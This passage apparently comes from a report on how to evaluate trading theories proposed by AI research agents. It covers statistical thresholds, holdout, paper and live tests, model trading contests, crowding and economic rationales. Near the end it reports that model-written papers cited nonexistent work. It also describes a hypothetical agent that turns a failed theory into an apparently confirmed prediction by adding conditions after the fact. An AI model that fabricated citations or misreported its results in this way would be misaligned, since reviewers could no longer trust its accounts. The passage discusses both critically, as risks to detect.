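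Chen (2024), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Most of Chen's bounds imply that at least 75% of the findings are true, and the tightest implies at least 91%. To see how such a bound works, suppose researchers test 1,000 predictors and 200 have a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction. Even if all 1,000 were worthless, only about 50 would pass that threshold by chance, so at most about 50 of the 200, or a quarter, are false.

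According to Chen, Harvey, Liu and Zhu's estimates imply a similar rate, but the three researchers concluded otherwise because they equated "insignificant" with "false". In the table above, 485 of the 500 real theories are insignificant with five years of data and a hurdle of 3. A theory that fails a strict test is unproven, which is a good reason not to trade on it but doesn't show that it is false. The same applies to many of the failed replications.

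The weak point of such a bound is the figure of 1,000 predictors tried. If researchers had tried 10,000 to find those 200, without reporting them all, luck alone could account for all 200. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, prove that nobody can recover the false discovery rate from reported results alone when those results come from search and selection. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, try to avoid this problem with a method that makes no assumption about the number tried, and again arrive at a minimum t-statistic of 3. They also recommend the local false discovery rate, the probability that a theory with a particular t-statistic is false. This is more useful to a reviewer than an average over everything that passed, because a theory that barely passes is more doubtful than one with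 a much higher t-statistic.

Chen's case against the claim that most published predictors are flukes is convincing if the count of tests is roughly right. But a "true" predictor in this debate is one whose average return over the sample was not due to chance. It may still be too weak to cover trading costs, or may have stopped working since publication.

The reassurance also doesn't carry over easily to research agents. In the first round of Liu and colleagues' study, 44% of proposals passed a test that 2.5% of worthless ones would pass, so the same arithmetic suggests that at most 6% of the proposals that passed were false. But the bound holds only for theories chosen without help from earlier results. In this study, the prompt included results for simpler signals on the same data, and the model had read the literature on which signals worked. An agent that learns from the past will rarely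 propose a theory that meets the condition.

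## Testing on unseen data and in live markets

Correcting for the number of trials can only discount a backtest's results. To learn anything new about the winning theory in the running example, the firm needs returns from days that the search never used. It can get them from a holdout, repeated tests that move through time, simulated orders at live prices, or real trades with small sums. Each method can expose problems that the previous one misses, but all of them take a long time to show whether a theory makes money.

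### How much time buys

The t-statistic grows with the square root of time, so a theory with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 / 0.6)², or about eleven, years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then it has only a 50% chance of passing, because the measured value is as likely to fall below its expectation as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about 22 years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 | Chance of trailing cash in the first year |
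|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7% |

The upper rows are the realistic ones for many strategies. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes residual Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 as common among CTAs, funds that mostly follow trends in futures markets.

A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so its 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 2. If the example's theory shows a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 in its first live year, the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.8. Recording returns hourly instead of daily doesn't narrow this interval, because the average return depends only on the portfolio's starting and ending values.

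Risk takes much less time to measure than average return. A firm can estimate volatility to within about 9% of its true value from a year of daily returns (252 observations). If the portfolio's volatility is 10% and the market's is 16%, the firm can also estimate beta to within about 0.08. A year of trading is therefore a good test of whether the portfolio has the risks its designers intended, even though it is too short to test well whether the theory makes money.

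Independent bets shorten the wait. If the theory works in four markets, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 in each and uncorrelated results, total profit quadruples while volatility only doubles. The combined Sharpe ratio is then 1.2, and the wait falls from eleven years to under three. In general, N independent bets of equal quality multiply the Sharpe ratio by √N. But if the results in the four markets have a correlation of 0.3, the combined ratio is only 0.87 and the wait is over five years. Adding more markets with the same correlation cannot raise the ratio above 1.1.

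Researchers can easily overcount independent bets, because shares move together on the same day. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three language models score 100 US shares on each of 241 days in 2024, with different amounts of reasoning. They collected 808,800 predictions but, for this reason, based their main tests on 241 daily portfolio returns. None of the nine main comparisons established a worthwhile gain from extra reasoning. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found that treating every position as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, which is like counting each real observation six times.

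### From one holdout to many

The firm in the running example planned to hold out 2024 and 2025. Over two years, a theory with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2.1, and one with a ratio of 0.6 has only 0.85. If the holdout Sharpe ratio is 0.1, its confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.5, so the backtest figure is at the limit of what is plausible. A two-year holdout can therefore expose a badly inflated backtest but can't confirm a modest edge.

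*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models this way. Each model wrote code to score 3,042 Chinese shares, tried at most five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and submitted one to be tested on sealed data from 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the 75 shares with the highest scores and paid trading costs. The models were tested at different reasoning-effort settings, for a total of 38 runs. Thirteen runs made money, but only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat an equal holding of all the shares, returning 18.4% against 17.1%. Its portfolio also fell 36% from its peak during the year, and a lead of about one percentage point in a single year could easily be luck.

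Feedback raised scores more on the data it came from than on the sealed year. Qian and colleagues compared each model's best run with its best attempt without feedback. On average, the best run scored 10.4 points higher out of 100 on the research years and 5.7 points higher on the sealed year. The sealed-year return improved for only four of the nine models.

Part of the shortfall came from holding cash. Most runs had less than half their money in shares, so they were bound to trail a rising market. GPT-6 Astra's best run earned 10.7% by staying out of the market on 75% of days, including the fall in early 2024. When choosing shares, six of the nine models ranked the whole list with some skill, but their top tenth, which the portfolio bought from, earned less than the second or third tenth. A firm that checks only the average correlation between scores and returns would miss this.

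The models' training text almost certainly covered 2024, which should have helped them, so their poor results are stronger evidence against them. But the test covered only one market in one year, and the firm behind the benchmark, Einsia AI, lists its own strategy far above all nine models.

Walk-forward testing repeats the holdout test over successive periods, so a reviewer can see how a theory does in both calm and turbulent markets. In *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025) trained a system on one year of data, tested it on the next quarter, then moved forward a quarter and repeated the process. They ran 34 such tests between 2015 and 2024, on 100 US shares. People had written the five trading ideas, and a simple learning program chose among them. The system earned 0.55% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, and the return was not statistically significant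 (t-statistic 0.96). On average it lost money up to 2019 and made money afterwards, but that difference was not significant either.

Deep and colleagues estimate that they would need about 540 quarters (135 years) of data for an 80% chance of detecting an edge this small. That figure fits a comparison between two groups, but they tested one average against zero. The usual formula for that test gives about 270 quarters, which is still 68 years.

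Their study also shows how market exposure can go unnoticed. They call the strategy market-neutral because its beta was only 0.058, but the beta was low largely because the system kept about 80% of its money in cash. The market rose 13.2% a year, so even that beta would account for a return of about 0.8% a year (0.058 times 13.2%). The strategy earned less than that, so its small profit may have come entirely from the market.

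Strategies tend to perform worse in longer and broader tests. Gençay cites a 2025 re-evaluation of published language-model strategies across two decades and more than a hundred assets, in which their reported advantages shrank substantially.

A proper walk-forward test of a research agent has to repeat the whole search in each window. If the firm picks the winning theory using all the data from 2019 to 2023 and then tests it window by window over those same years, every test quarter has already influenced the choice. The firm can repeat the search, but a 2026 model's training data covers the years after the 2019 window, so walk-forward testing is safer for refitting the numbers in a fixed formula.

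### Simulated trading on live prices

In paper trading, the system sends simulated orders at current prices, which rules out look-ahead. The firm also learns whether data arrive on time, how long decisions take and what breaks. In one of Barton and colleagues' systems, a quota error that a backtest would not have shown left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders during one 48-hour window.

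The simulated trade is the weak point. A simulator may fill an order to buy at 100 as soon as the price touches 100, but in a real market the order waits behind others and is most likely to trade when the price keeps falling. Barton and colleagues also assumed no slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) and no funding charges on leveraged positions in their simulator.

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 32 trading methods on ten large cryptocurrencies. They trained and tuned the methods on data up to 2024 and backtested them on data from 2025. They then tried 14 of them in paper trading and four of those in the live market with real money. The table shows some of the returns.

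| Method | Backtest on 2025 | Paper, 4 June to 21 September 2026 | Paper, 24 August to 21 September | Real money, same four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATs, a neural network | 71.7% | −8.8% | not in the live test | not in the live test |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree model | 41.9% | 27.5% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| LSTM, a neural network | 32.9% | 34.1% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| TRA, a neural network | 25.1% | −3.0% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
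| Qwen, a language model | −68.6% | 37.8% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The 2025 backtest was a proper holdout, and 23 of the 24 conventional machine learning methods made money in it while Bitcoin fell. Yu and colleagues then picked eight of the best for paper trading, and only two of those eight made money. The other six methods, most of them built on language models, had all lost money in 2025 but now made money. One good year on unseen data was a poor guide to the next few months. TRA, which beat QuantaAlpha on Chinese shares, lost money here.

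Yu and colleagues also reran the backtest on the same days as the paper trading. For the eight machine learning methods, the two results differed by only about five percentage points on average, so poor simulation of trades can't explain most of the collapse. Either the methods had fitted chance patterns in earlier data or the market had changed.

For the Qwen method, the rerun gave 11.4% and paper trading gave 37.8%. Some of that gap probably comes from the language model, which can make different choices each time it runs, rather than from execution. To measure the effect of execution, a firm has to replay the model's logged decisions instead of running the model again.

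The same kind of model can also perform differently in different tests. In *AlphaCrafter* (2026), an LSTM did well in backtests on shares but much worse in paper trading through a broker, whereas an LSTM held up in Yu and colleagues' paper trading.

### Trading with small sums

Real orders show the prices the firm actually gets. In the four weeks of live trading, the gap between the intended and actual price was about six times as large as in paper trading, even though the average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. Three of the four methods earned less than their paper versions over the same days.

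None of the four methods beat Bitcoin. But an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over four weeks has a standard error of about 3.6, so the returns can't show whether any method has skill. The evidence on trading prices is more useful, because every order adds a measurement.

A small live test still understates market impact, the price movement that the firm's own orders cause. A common rule of thumb is that impact grows with the square root of the order's share of daily trading. For a share with daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume would move the price by about 0.2%, and an order one hundredth of that size would move it by 0.02%. If the firm replaces its whole portfolio every month, it buys and sells everything twelve times a year, so impact costs about 0.5% a year in the small test and 4.8% at full size, which could wipe out the strategy's edge. The safest way to measure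 this cost is to increase the sums invested in steps and check it at each step.

The firm can combine the returns from these stages. Two years of holdout, one of paper trading and one of small trades give four years of unseen returns, if nobody changed the rule and the earlier returns include the costs measured later. With a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the expected t-statistic over four years is only 1.2, so the decision to trade at full size will still depend partly on judgement.

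### Live contests between models

Public contests test language models on prices that nobody could have known in advance, but most are very short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days. If 21 models with no skill traded independently for that long, the best would be expected to have an annualised Sharpe ratio above 4 by chance.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that agents can trade profitably in real time. DeepFundAgent, the most consistent agent in the study, had Sharpe ratios of 1.39 on Tesla and 1.96 on the drug company BioMarin. But the reported returns and volatility imply that the test lasted only two to three months, which is too short to rule out luck.

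Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gives each model $10,000. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports on its first season, and a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor covers a later season. Barton and colleagues, whose company builds trading agents, report on two much larger groups.

| Test | Models | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
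| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek, Qwen | October to early November 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen made money; GPT-5 and Gemini lost over half |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | eight models, including Grok 4.20 | two weeks, four contests | 6 of 32 results were profitable |
| DX Terminal Pro, speculative crypto tokens | Qwen3-235B in 3,505 accounts | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 16% of accounts made money |
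| DXAP, leveraged contracts, mostly simulated money | mainly qwen3.7-plus, in over 500 agents | June to August 2026 | $217,000 lost by 26 July |

Without fees, the DXAP loss would still have been $148,000, so trading costs were not the main problem. The simulator's assumptions also favored higher returns, which makes the loss more convincing. In the DX Terminal Pro test, each trade cost 2.3%, enough to make most strategies unprofitable. Luck also affected the results, as in one comparison where two agents had identical instructions and schedules 15 minutes apart, but one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

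According to the Bloomberg article, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. The median model made money in only two of them, but at least one model made money in every contest, so a company can nearly always find a winner to advertise.

These contests, like Wang's benchmark, mostly test whether a model can pick trades, and *Quant-Arena* is closer to a research agent's work. The contestants also lack the data and trading systems of a large hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public results are therefore probably biased towards failure, although secrecy is not evidence of success.

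### What happened to earlier backtests

Older studies cover far more strategies, nearly all devised by people. In 2016, Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth examined 888 strategies that users had built on Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing trading code. Backtest measures such as the Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² below 0.025). Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms* reproduces the study's main findings.

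The short test period, as little as six months, explains much of that low figure, which is often quoted as proof that backtests are useless. Suppose the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each backtest covered five years. Over six months, luck alone would give measured Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even backtests with no overfitting would give an R² of only about 0.06. Performance fell further short of the backtest when users had run more backtests, which is better evidence of overfitting. Backtests predicted volatility and the largest fall from a peak better than they predicted returns.

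Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies that 15 investment banks had sold to clients. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live use between 2005 and 2015, and that the typical fall was 73%. The researchers chose the 215 from about 3,000 strategies because those 215 had enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). If banks tended to withdraw failing strategies early, the sample missed many of them and the true fall was larger.

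*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) is a newer study of the same kind of product, with a much larger sample. It compared 1,726 strategies from ten institutions in the twelve months before and after launch. At a volatility of 10%, the average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0% a year, equivalent to a drop in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. The returns exclude trading costs, and the sample excludes strategies the institutions never launched, so the real gap is probably wider.

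McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from academic papers. Returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 10% a year in the original sample would on average have earned 7.4% a year between the end of the sample and publication, and 4.2% a year after that.

### Separating the causes

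A theory can underperform because it was overfitted, trading cost more than expected, the market changed, or competitors trade the same signal. It can also have a bad year by chance. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

Costs are the easiest to isolate. Suppose the example's theory beat cash by 15% a year in its backtest, with 10% volatility, and by 3% in its first live year. The firm reruns the original code on that year's prices and gets 5%. Execution cost two percentage points, and this estimate is fairly reliable because both figures cover the same days. The other ten points are much harder to explain. Luck alone gives a single year's return a standard deviation of ten points, so the theory may be no worse than before.

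A changed market should hurt similar theories too. Liu compared each strategy with the average of its peers, such as other momentum strategies, and found that most of the apparent information in the backtest disappeared. Institutions had often launched strategies after the whole group had done well. The fall after launch was over four percentage points larger for strategies launched after the best runs than for those launched after the worst. A research agent can have the same problem, because the best of its 100 theories will tend to be one that suited 2019 to 2023. Comparing that theory with ordinary strategies of the same type over those years helps to show how much of its return was specific to the theory.

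Competition and overfitting are harder to tell apart. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in returns before publication as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, and attribute the further 32-point drop after publication to investors who had read the papers. To support this, they show that returns held up better among shares that are risky or hard to trade, where copying the strategy would be costly for competitors.

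The Paris hedge fund firm CFM puts more weight on overfitting. In CFM's *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, the year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell, which fits either overfitting or copying by competitors. But the number of operations needed to calculate the signal was another important predictor. This suggests overfitting, because complicated formulas overfit more easily and competitors have no obvious reason to prefer copying them. Both causes are probably real. For a formula that a firm has kept secret, overfitting is the more likely cause, unless competitors have found the same idea independently.

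### Crowding and shared models

Crowding means many investors hold the same positions. It reduces profits gradually, because competitors buy before the price has moved. It can also cause sudden losses. If one fund has to sell, prices fall, others with the same holdings lose money, and some of them have to sell too. A backtest can't show this danger if the competitors arrived after the test period.

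Shared AI models could make crowding worse. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas, argues that dozens of funds using the same two or three models and the same news will converge on the same positions. Barton and colleagues saw an extreme version of this on 1 March 2026, when 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Over the three-week test, the average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47%.

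Those accounts shared software as well as a model, and they could choose from only 12 tokens. In the company's second system, agents saw a list of the three fastest-rising contracts and were about 1.75 times as likely to buy the third as the fourth, which was not on the list. Shared software can therefore cause herding whichever model a firm uses.

Different models agree less. Among the nine in *Quant-Arena*, the average correlation between two models' share scores was 0.47, but their lists of 75 shares overlapped by only 6.1%, or about nine shares. Two random lists would have about two in common. The closest pair, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had about 39 in common despite coming from different companies, so using another supplier's model doesn't guarantee different trades. Eight of the nine models also favoured smaller companies. If investors sold small companies generally,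 funds following these models could lose money together while holding mostly different shares.

The losses of quantitative funds in the summer of 2025 often come up in this debate. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative share funds lost 4.2% from June to late July, while US shares rose about 8%. Shares that many funds had bet against rose, while profitable companies and recent winners lagged. MSCI also found that shares with similar characteristics moved together less than before, which suggests some funds were closing crowded positions.

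This is reasonable evidence that crowding contributed to the losses, though MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings and presents its explanation only as plausible. It is not evidence that AI caused them, because the patterns involved, such as momentum and profitability, are decades old, and quantitative funds lost money together in a similar way in August 2007, long before language models. The losses also did not show that the signals had stopped working, since funds recovered about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

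Crowded trades have since hurt systematic funds again. In July 2026, Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that such funds' average gain for the year had fallen from 14.4% to 10.8% in just over two weeks. The "AI" in the headline refers to the shares that fell, and the article does not show that the funds had used the same models.

Settling the question would require comparing the holdings of funds that use the same model with those of similar funds that don't, but funds rarely disclose enough for that. A firm can check its own theory by giving several off-the-shelf models the same public data and a plain request for trading ideas. If they keep proposing the theory, competitors have probably seen it too, and the firm should expect a smaller profit and worse losses when others sell.

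## Judging whether the economic explanation adds evidence

A reviewer who cannot wait ten years for returns usually looks at the theory's economic rationale, the stated reason why a pattern should exist and persist. Research agents attach a rationale to every formula, so a firm has to decide how much weight a convincing one deserves.

Suppose, as before, that 5% of an agent's theories rest on a real pattern with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless. In the running example, the winning theory has a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. A real theory is about 23 times as likely as a worthless one to produce that result, so the odds that the winner is real rise from 5:95 to about 1.2:1, or a 55% chance. If 20% of the theories were real, the same backtest would give an 85% chance.

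A rationale can raise the odds that a pattern is real in the same way, but only if convincing rationales accompany real patterns more often than worthless ones. If reviewers accept 80% of the rationales for real patterns and 40% of those for worthless ones, an accepted rationale doubles the odds, which raises the probability that the pattern is real from 55% to 71%. If they accept 80% of both, the probability stays at 55%.

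### The case for requiring a rationale

Six price and volume series, 20 operations that combine two series and ten look-back periods allow 7,200 very short formulas, and longer ones add many more. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* that most valid formulas are economically implausible, statistically unstable, redundant or impossible to trade, though they don't measure the proportion. A firm that requires a reason before each test can skip many of these formulas. Cutting the agent's 100 trials to ten would raise its winner's deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.70 to 0.94, but only if the firm drops the other 90 before testing them. If it drops them after testing because their rationales look weak, it must still count all 100 trials.

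A rationale can also help the firm decide when to stop using a rule. Suppose a rule buys shares that have just left an index, on the theory that index funds had to sell them all at once and pushed the price too low. The rule should stop working if index funds start to spread their sales over several months, and the firm can watch for that. Without a rationale, the firm can judge the rule only by its returns, and one bad year is weak evidence because even a good rule with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 trails cash in about one year in four.

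The explanation also affects how long a pattern can be expected to last. A pattern that rewards investors for bearing a risk can survive publicity, because many people who know about the reward still won't want the risk. A pattern caused by investors who have to trade, such as index funds, can last as long as the rules that bind them. A pattern caused by other investors' mistakes is less dependable, because competitors will correct the mistakes unless something makes that costly. If nobody can say why a pattern exists, the only reason to expect it to continue is that it has lasted so far.

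### Lueck and Asness

Martin Lueck has held this view for decades. He co-founded AHL, one of the earliest systematic trading firms, and is now president of Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he says he will not put his name to positions he can't explain and needs "some kind of hypothesis". He is happy for language models to organise data, run tests and prepare presentations, but he wants researchers to think about what they are researching rather than just hand over data and ask for relationships.

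By contrast, Cliff Asness, the founder of AQR, told the same newspaper that his firm was "surrendering more to the machines". AQR trades on some patterns its researchers cannot explain and uses machine learning to decide how much money to put into trades. Asness expects this to be harder to explain to clients in a bad period, but thinks it is clearly worth it. Lueck found him persuasive but still disagrees.

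Lueck's reasons have more to do with accountability than with evidence. He left AHL's owner, Man Group, in 1995 partly because he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models. According to Hedgeweek, he thinks this understanding matters most when markets are under stress. A manager who knows why the fund holds a position can tell clients what might go wrong, and may notice when the reason no longer applies. These are benefits even if explained patterns are no more reliable than unexplained ones, a question on which neither man offers data.

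### Causal models

Marcos López de Prado, who helped devise the deflated Sharpe ratio, argues in his 2023 book *Causal Factor Investing* that most researchers who study what drives returns report correlations without saying what causes what. He wants them to go well beyond telling a story by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, using it to choose the statistical model, and proposing an experiment that could prove the diagram wrong.

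The diagram determines which variables a researcher should control for. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for physics education researchers, gives a numerical example. X raises Z by 0.20 per unit, and X and Z both affect a third variable, Y. A regression of Z on X correctly gives 0.20, but adding Y as a control changes the coefficient on X to −0.19. Y is a collider, a variable that two others both influence, and controlling for it creates a false link between them.

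In a backtest, X could be a signal, Z next month's return and Y next month's trading volume. A researcher who controls for volume would conclude that the signal predicts losses and would bet against it. But nobody knows next month's volume on the day of the trade, so the relationship that applies to the investor is the one without the control, +0.20, and the bet is in the wrong direction. Correcting for the number of trials would not help, because the error does not come from chance. *Rethinking Beta* (2025) warns against the same mistake with realised volatility and liquidity.

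Leaving out a common cause is the opposite error. *Rethinking Beta* applies this to the link between a share and the market index. Economic news and changes in investors' appetite for risk move both, so a high beta may show that they respond to the same news rather than that the market moves the share. One test is to add good measures of the news to the regression, which should shrink the beta if this reading is right, especially on days with large shocks.

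*Rethinking Beta* draws seven causal diagrams for the relationship between a share and the index, and the correlation between the two cannot settle which is correct. A fund can also use beta to hedge without knowing the cause, as long as the relationship stays stable. And a language model can draw a plausible diagram about as easily as it can write a plausible paragraph. A diagram is useful mainly because its arrows imply specific results, which make a rationale easier to test, but it adds no evidence until someone checks those results.

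### Published theories against 29,000 ratios

If good rationales identify lasting patterns, signals that came with a published theory should hold up better than signals found by brute force. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares the two. The paper has had several revisions, and the figures here come from the March 2025 version.

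They compared 173 signals from academic journals with 29,315 ratios built mechanically from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts. Each ratio divided either one item by another, such as debt by sales, or the change in one item by last year's value of another. Each June, a simulated portfolio for each ratio bought the tenth of shares at one end of the ratio's ranking and bet against the tenth at the other end.

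One test compared each published signal with the average return of all the mined ratios that had a t-statistic beyond 2 in the years the original study used, usually about 6,000 ratios. Both the signal's return and the average were scaled to 1% a month over those years. Afterwards, the published signals earned 0.52% a month and the mined ratios 0.50%.

The result barely changed when the comparison was limited to mined ratios whose original returns and t-statistics were close to those of the published signal. Of the two most famous signals, only momentum beat similar mined ratios after its original sample, earning 0.72% a month against 0.52%. The value signal, which compares a company's accounting worth with its share price, earned 0.61% against 0.65%.

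Brute force did well here because many ratios in the pool had real predictive power. If all 29,000 ratios were worthless, about 5% of them, or roughly 1,450, would still exceed a t-statistic of 2 by luck. About 6,000 did, so by the reasoning behind Chen's earlier bound, no more than about a quarter were flukes. Chen and colleagues also tested a pool with no real predictors, made up of 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols. One such portfolio might buy shares that start with A and bet against those that start with B. The portfolios that passed the same test earned about zero afterwards.

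Some economic judgement did matter, because somebody had to think that company accounts have more to do with share returns than the alphabet does. That general belief seems to have mattered more than the detailed theories, which added little. When Chen and colleagues mined only the years from 1963 to 1980, the strongest ratios already pointed to themes that academics published later, including heavy corporate investment, the issue of new shares and rising inventories.

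### Did any kind of theory help?

Chen and colleagues read each original paper and sorted the signals by the explanation given. They classed 34 as rewards for risk and 105 as mispricing, meaning investors' errors. They found no clear view in the other 34 papers.

Risk-based signals lost about 66% of their return after the original sample, while the others lost about 43%, although risk explanations ought to do best for the reason given above. The economist John Cochrane wrote in a textbook that understanding the economic sources of risk was the "best hope" for finding patterns that last. The difference of 23 percentage points between the two groups has a standard error of 15, so it is weak evidence that risk-based signals do worse. There is much stronger evidence that a risk explanation gave no protection, because the data are clearly inconsistent with these signals keeping their full returns.

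Chen and colleagues suggest that journals often mistook mispricing for risk, or found risks that faded. Returns fell after publication. If investors had learned about a genuine risk from a journal, they would have sold the risky shares, which would have lowered the price and raised later returns.

Mathematical rigour did not help either. Only 24 of the signals came with a formal model, and the more elaborate the model, the lower the later returns. In one of the most careful models, companies with a lot of property suffer more when productivity falls, so investors should demand a higher return for holding them. That signal earned 0.08% a month between 2005 and 2023. But only six models were in the most elaborate group, too few to conclude that rigour lowers returns.

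The paper treats a past return as partly a lasting component and partly luck, and a theory helps only if it steers the search towards patterns with a larger lasting component. Reducing the number of theories is not enough, because ten picked at random from the agent's 100 would be no more likely to be real than the other 90. In this model, once the firm knows how good the pool is, it makes no difference how many theories were tried or whether the theory or the data came first. The 55% calculated earlier likewise depends on the 5% and not on the 100. But a firm seldom knows the 5%, and a record of how many theories the agent tried, and in what order, is one of the few ways to estimate it.

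### What the comparison leaves open

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to research published between 1973 and 2016. Many of the researchers probably settled on an explanation after seeing the result. If so, the study compares unexplained patterns with patterns explained afterwards, and it provides little evidence about theories that correctly predicted something new. The source of the patterns also matters, because ratios that pass a test over decades of accounting data are much better candidates than most patterns an agent finds in five years of daily prices.

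The paper's wording has become milder over time. An Interactive Brokers article describes a July 2023 version, titled *Peer-Reviewed Theory Does Not Help Predict the Cross-section of Stock Returns*, that covered 191 signals. According to the March 2025 abstract, risk-based signals underperformed. In the conclusion of the latest version, which the blogger himaginary (2026) quotes in *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns*, risk-based research does about as well as mining. Only papers with no view on the explanation show signs of doing better, and only modestly. Many of their signals use past returns, which the accounting ratios leave out, so even that small advantage may reflect different data. The study also looks at signals one at a time, while most funds combine them, a limitation acknowledged in the conclusion.

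Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Introducing the paper's latest version in Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2026), Tyler Cowen said that finance theory was "in even more trouble than we had thought". Varma, a physicist who moved into finance, says in *The Emperor Has No Alpha* that the paper confirms a long-held suspicion, and he insists that theories must predict and not just explain. Requiring predictions is a better lesson than giving up on theory, because the study shows that a journal's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to later returns, and most of those explanations never had to predict anything new.

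### Four theories for each result

A human researcher needs weeks to write a respectable explanation for a pattern, which used to limit how many explanations were written. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) deliberately removed this limit in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. They mined over 30,000 accounting signals, kept 95 that passed a demanding series of tests, and had a language model write several complete academic papers about each signal, each paper with a different theory.

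Their working paper, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), gives the steps for an earlier run that ended with 96 signals.

| Stage | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of accounting items | 31,460 |
| Enough companies and years of data, no duplicates | 17,074 |
| Significant when comparing the top and bottom tenth of shares | 7,102 |
| Still significant with three stricter kinds of portfolio | 640 |
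| Alpha beyond six standard factors | 183 |
| Robust against closely related published signals | 96 |

In that run, GPT-3.5-turbo gave each signal an academic-sounding name and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about it. The prompt set aside about 300 words of each introduction for economic mechanisms that would justify the signal, with citations. Some of the cited work did not exist. For the published version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 for four papers per signal, producing 380 papers in about 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

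All four papers on a signal report the same results. A reader of only one will find a theory that fits the evidence very well, because the model had the evidence when it wrote the theory. If the four theories exclude one another, at least 285 of the 380 papers give the wrong explanation, though the number could be lower because some of the theories may be compatible. A reviewer who found all four persuasive could not use persuasiveness to tell which one was right.

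The study shows that a model can write these papers, but Penn State's account describes no experiment in which readers tried to tell them from human work, though the headline suggests one. Every signal had also already passed strict tests, so the study doesn't show how well a model can explain a worthless pattern.

A firm can fill the second gap with its own test. It takes 40 signals that are not in the literature and has a language model explain each one. The model gets the real result for half of them and a result with the sign reversed for the other half, so that a signal that predicted gains appears to predict losses. Reviewers who don't know which is which then rate the explanations. If both halves get similar ratings, those reviewers should give no weight to a plausible story when they judge a theory. The result can change as models improve, and Velikov says that newer agentic systems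 already write much better papers than his did.

### Explaining a result afterwards

After-the-fact theorising, or HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), means presenting an explanation devised after seeing a result as if it had been the hypothesis tested. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing in 1998. Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that language models can be used to do this on an industrial scale.

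Suppose the agent sees that a rule lost heavily in March 2020 and adds a condition that switches it off in turbulent markets. It then reports that the pattern depends on calm markets and that the data confirm this. The original theory failed and the agent made the failure part of the hypothesis, but to the reviewer the theory appears to have made a specific prediction and passed.

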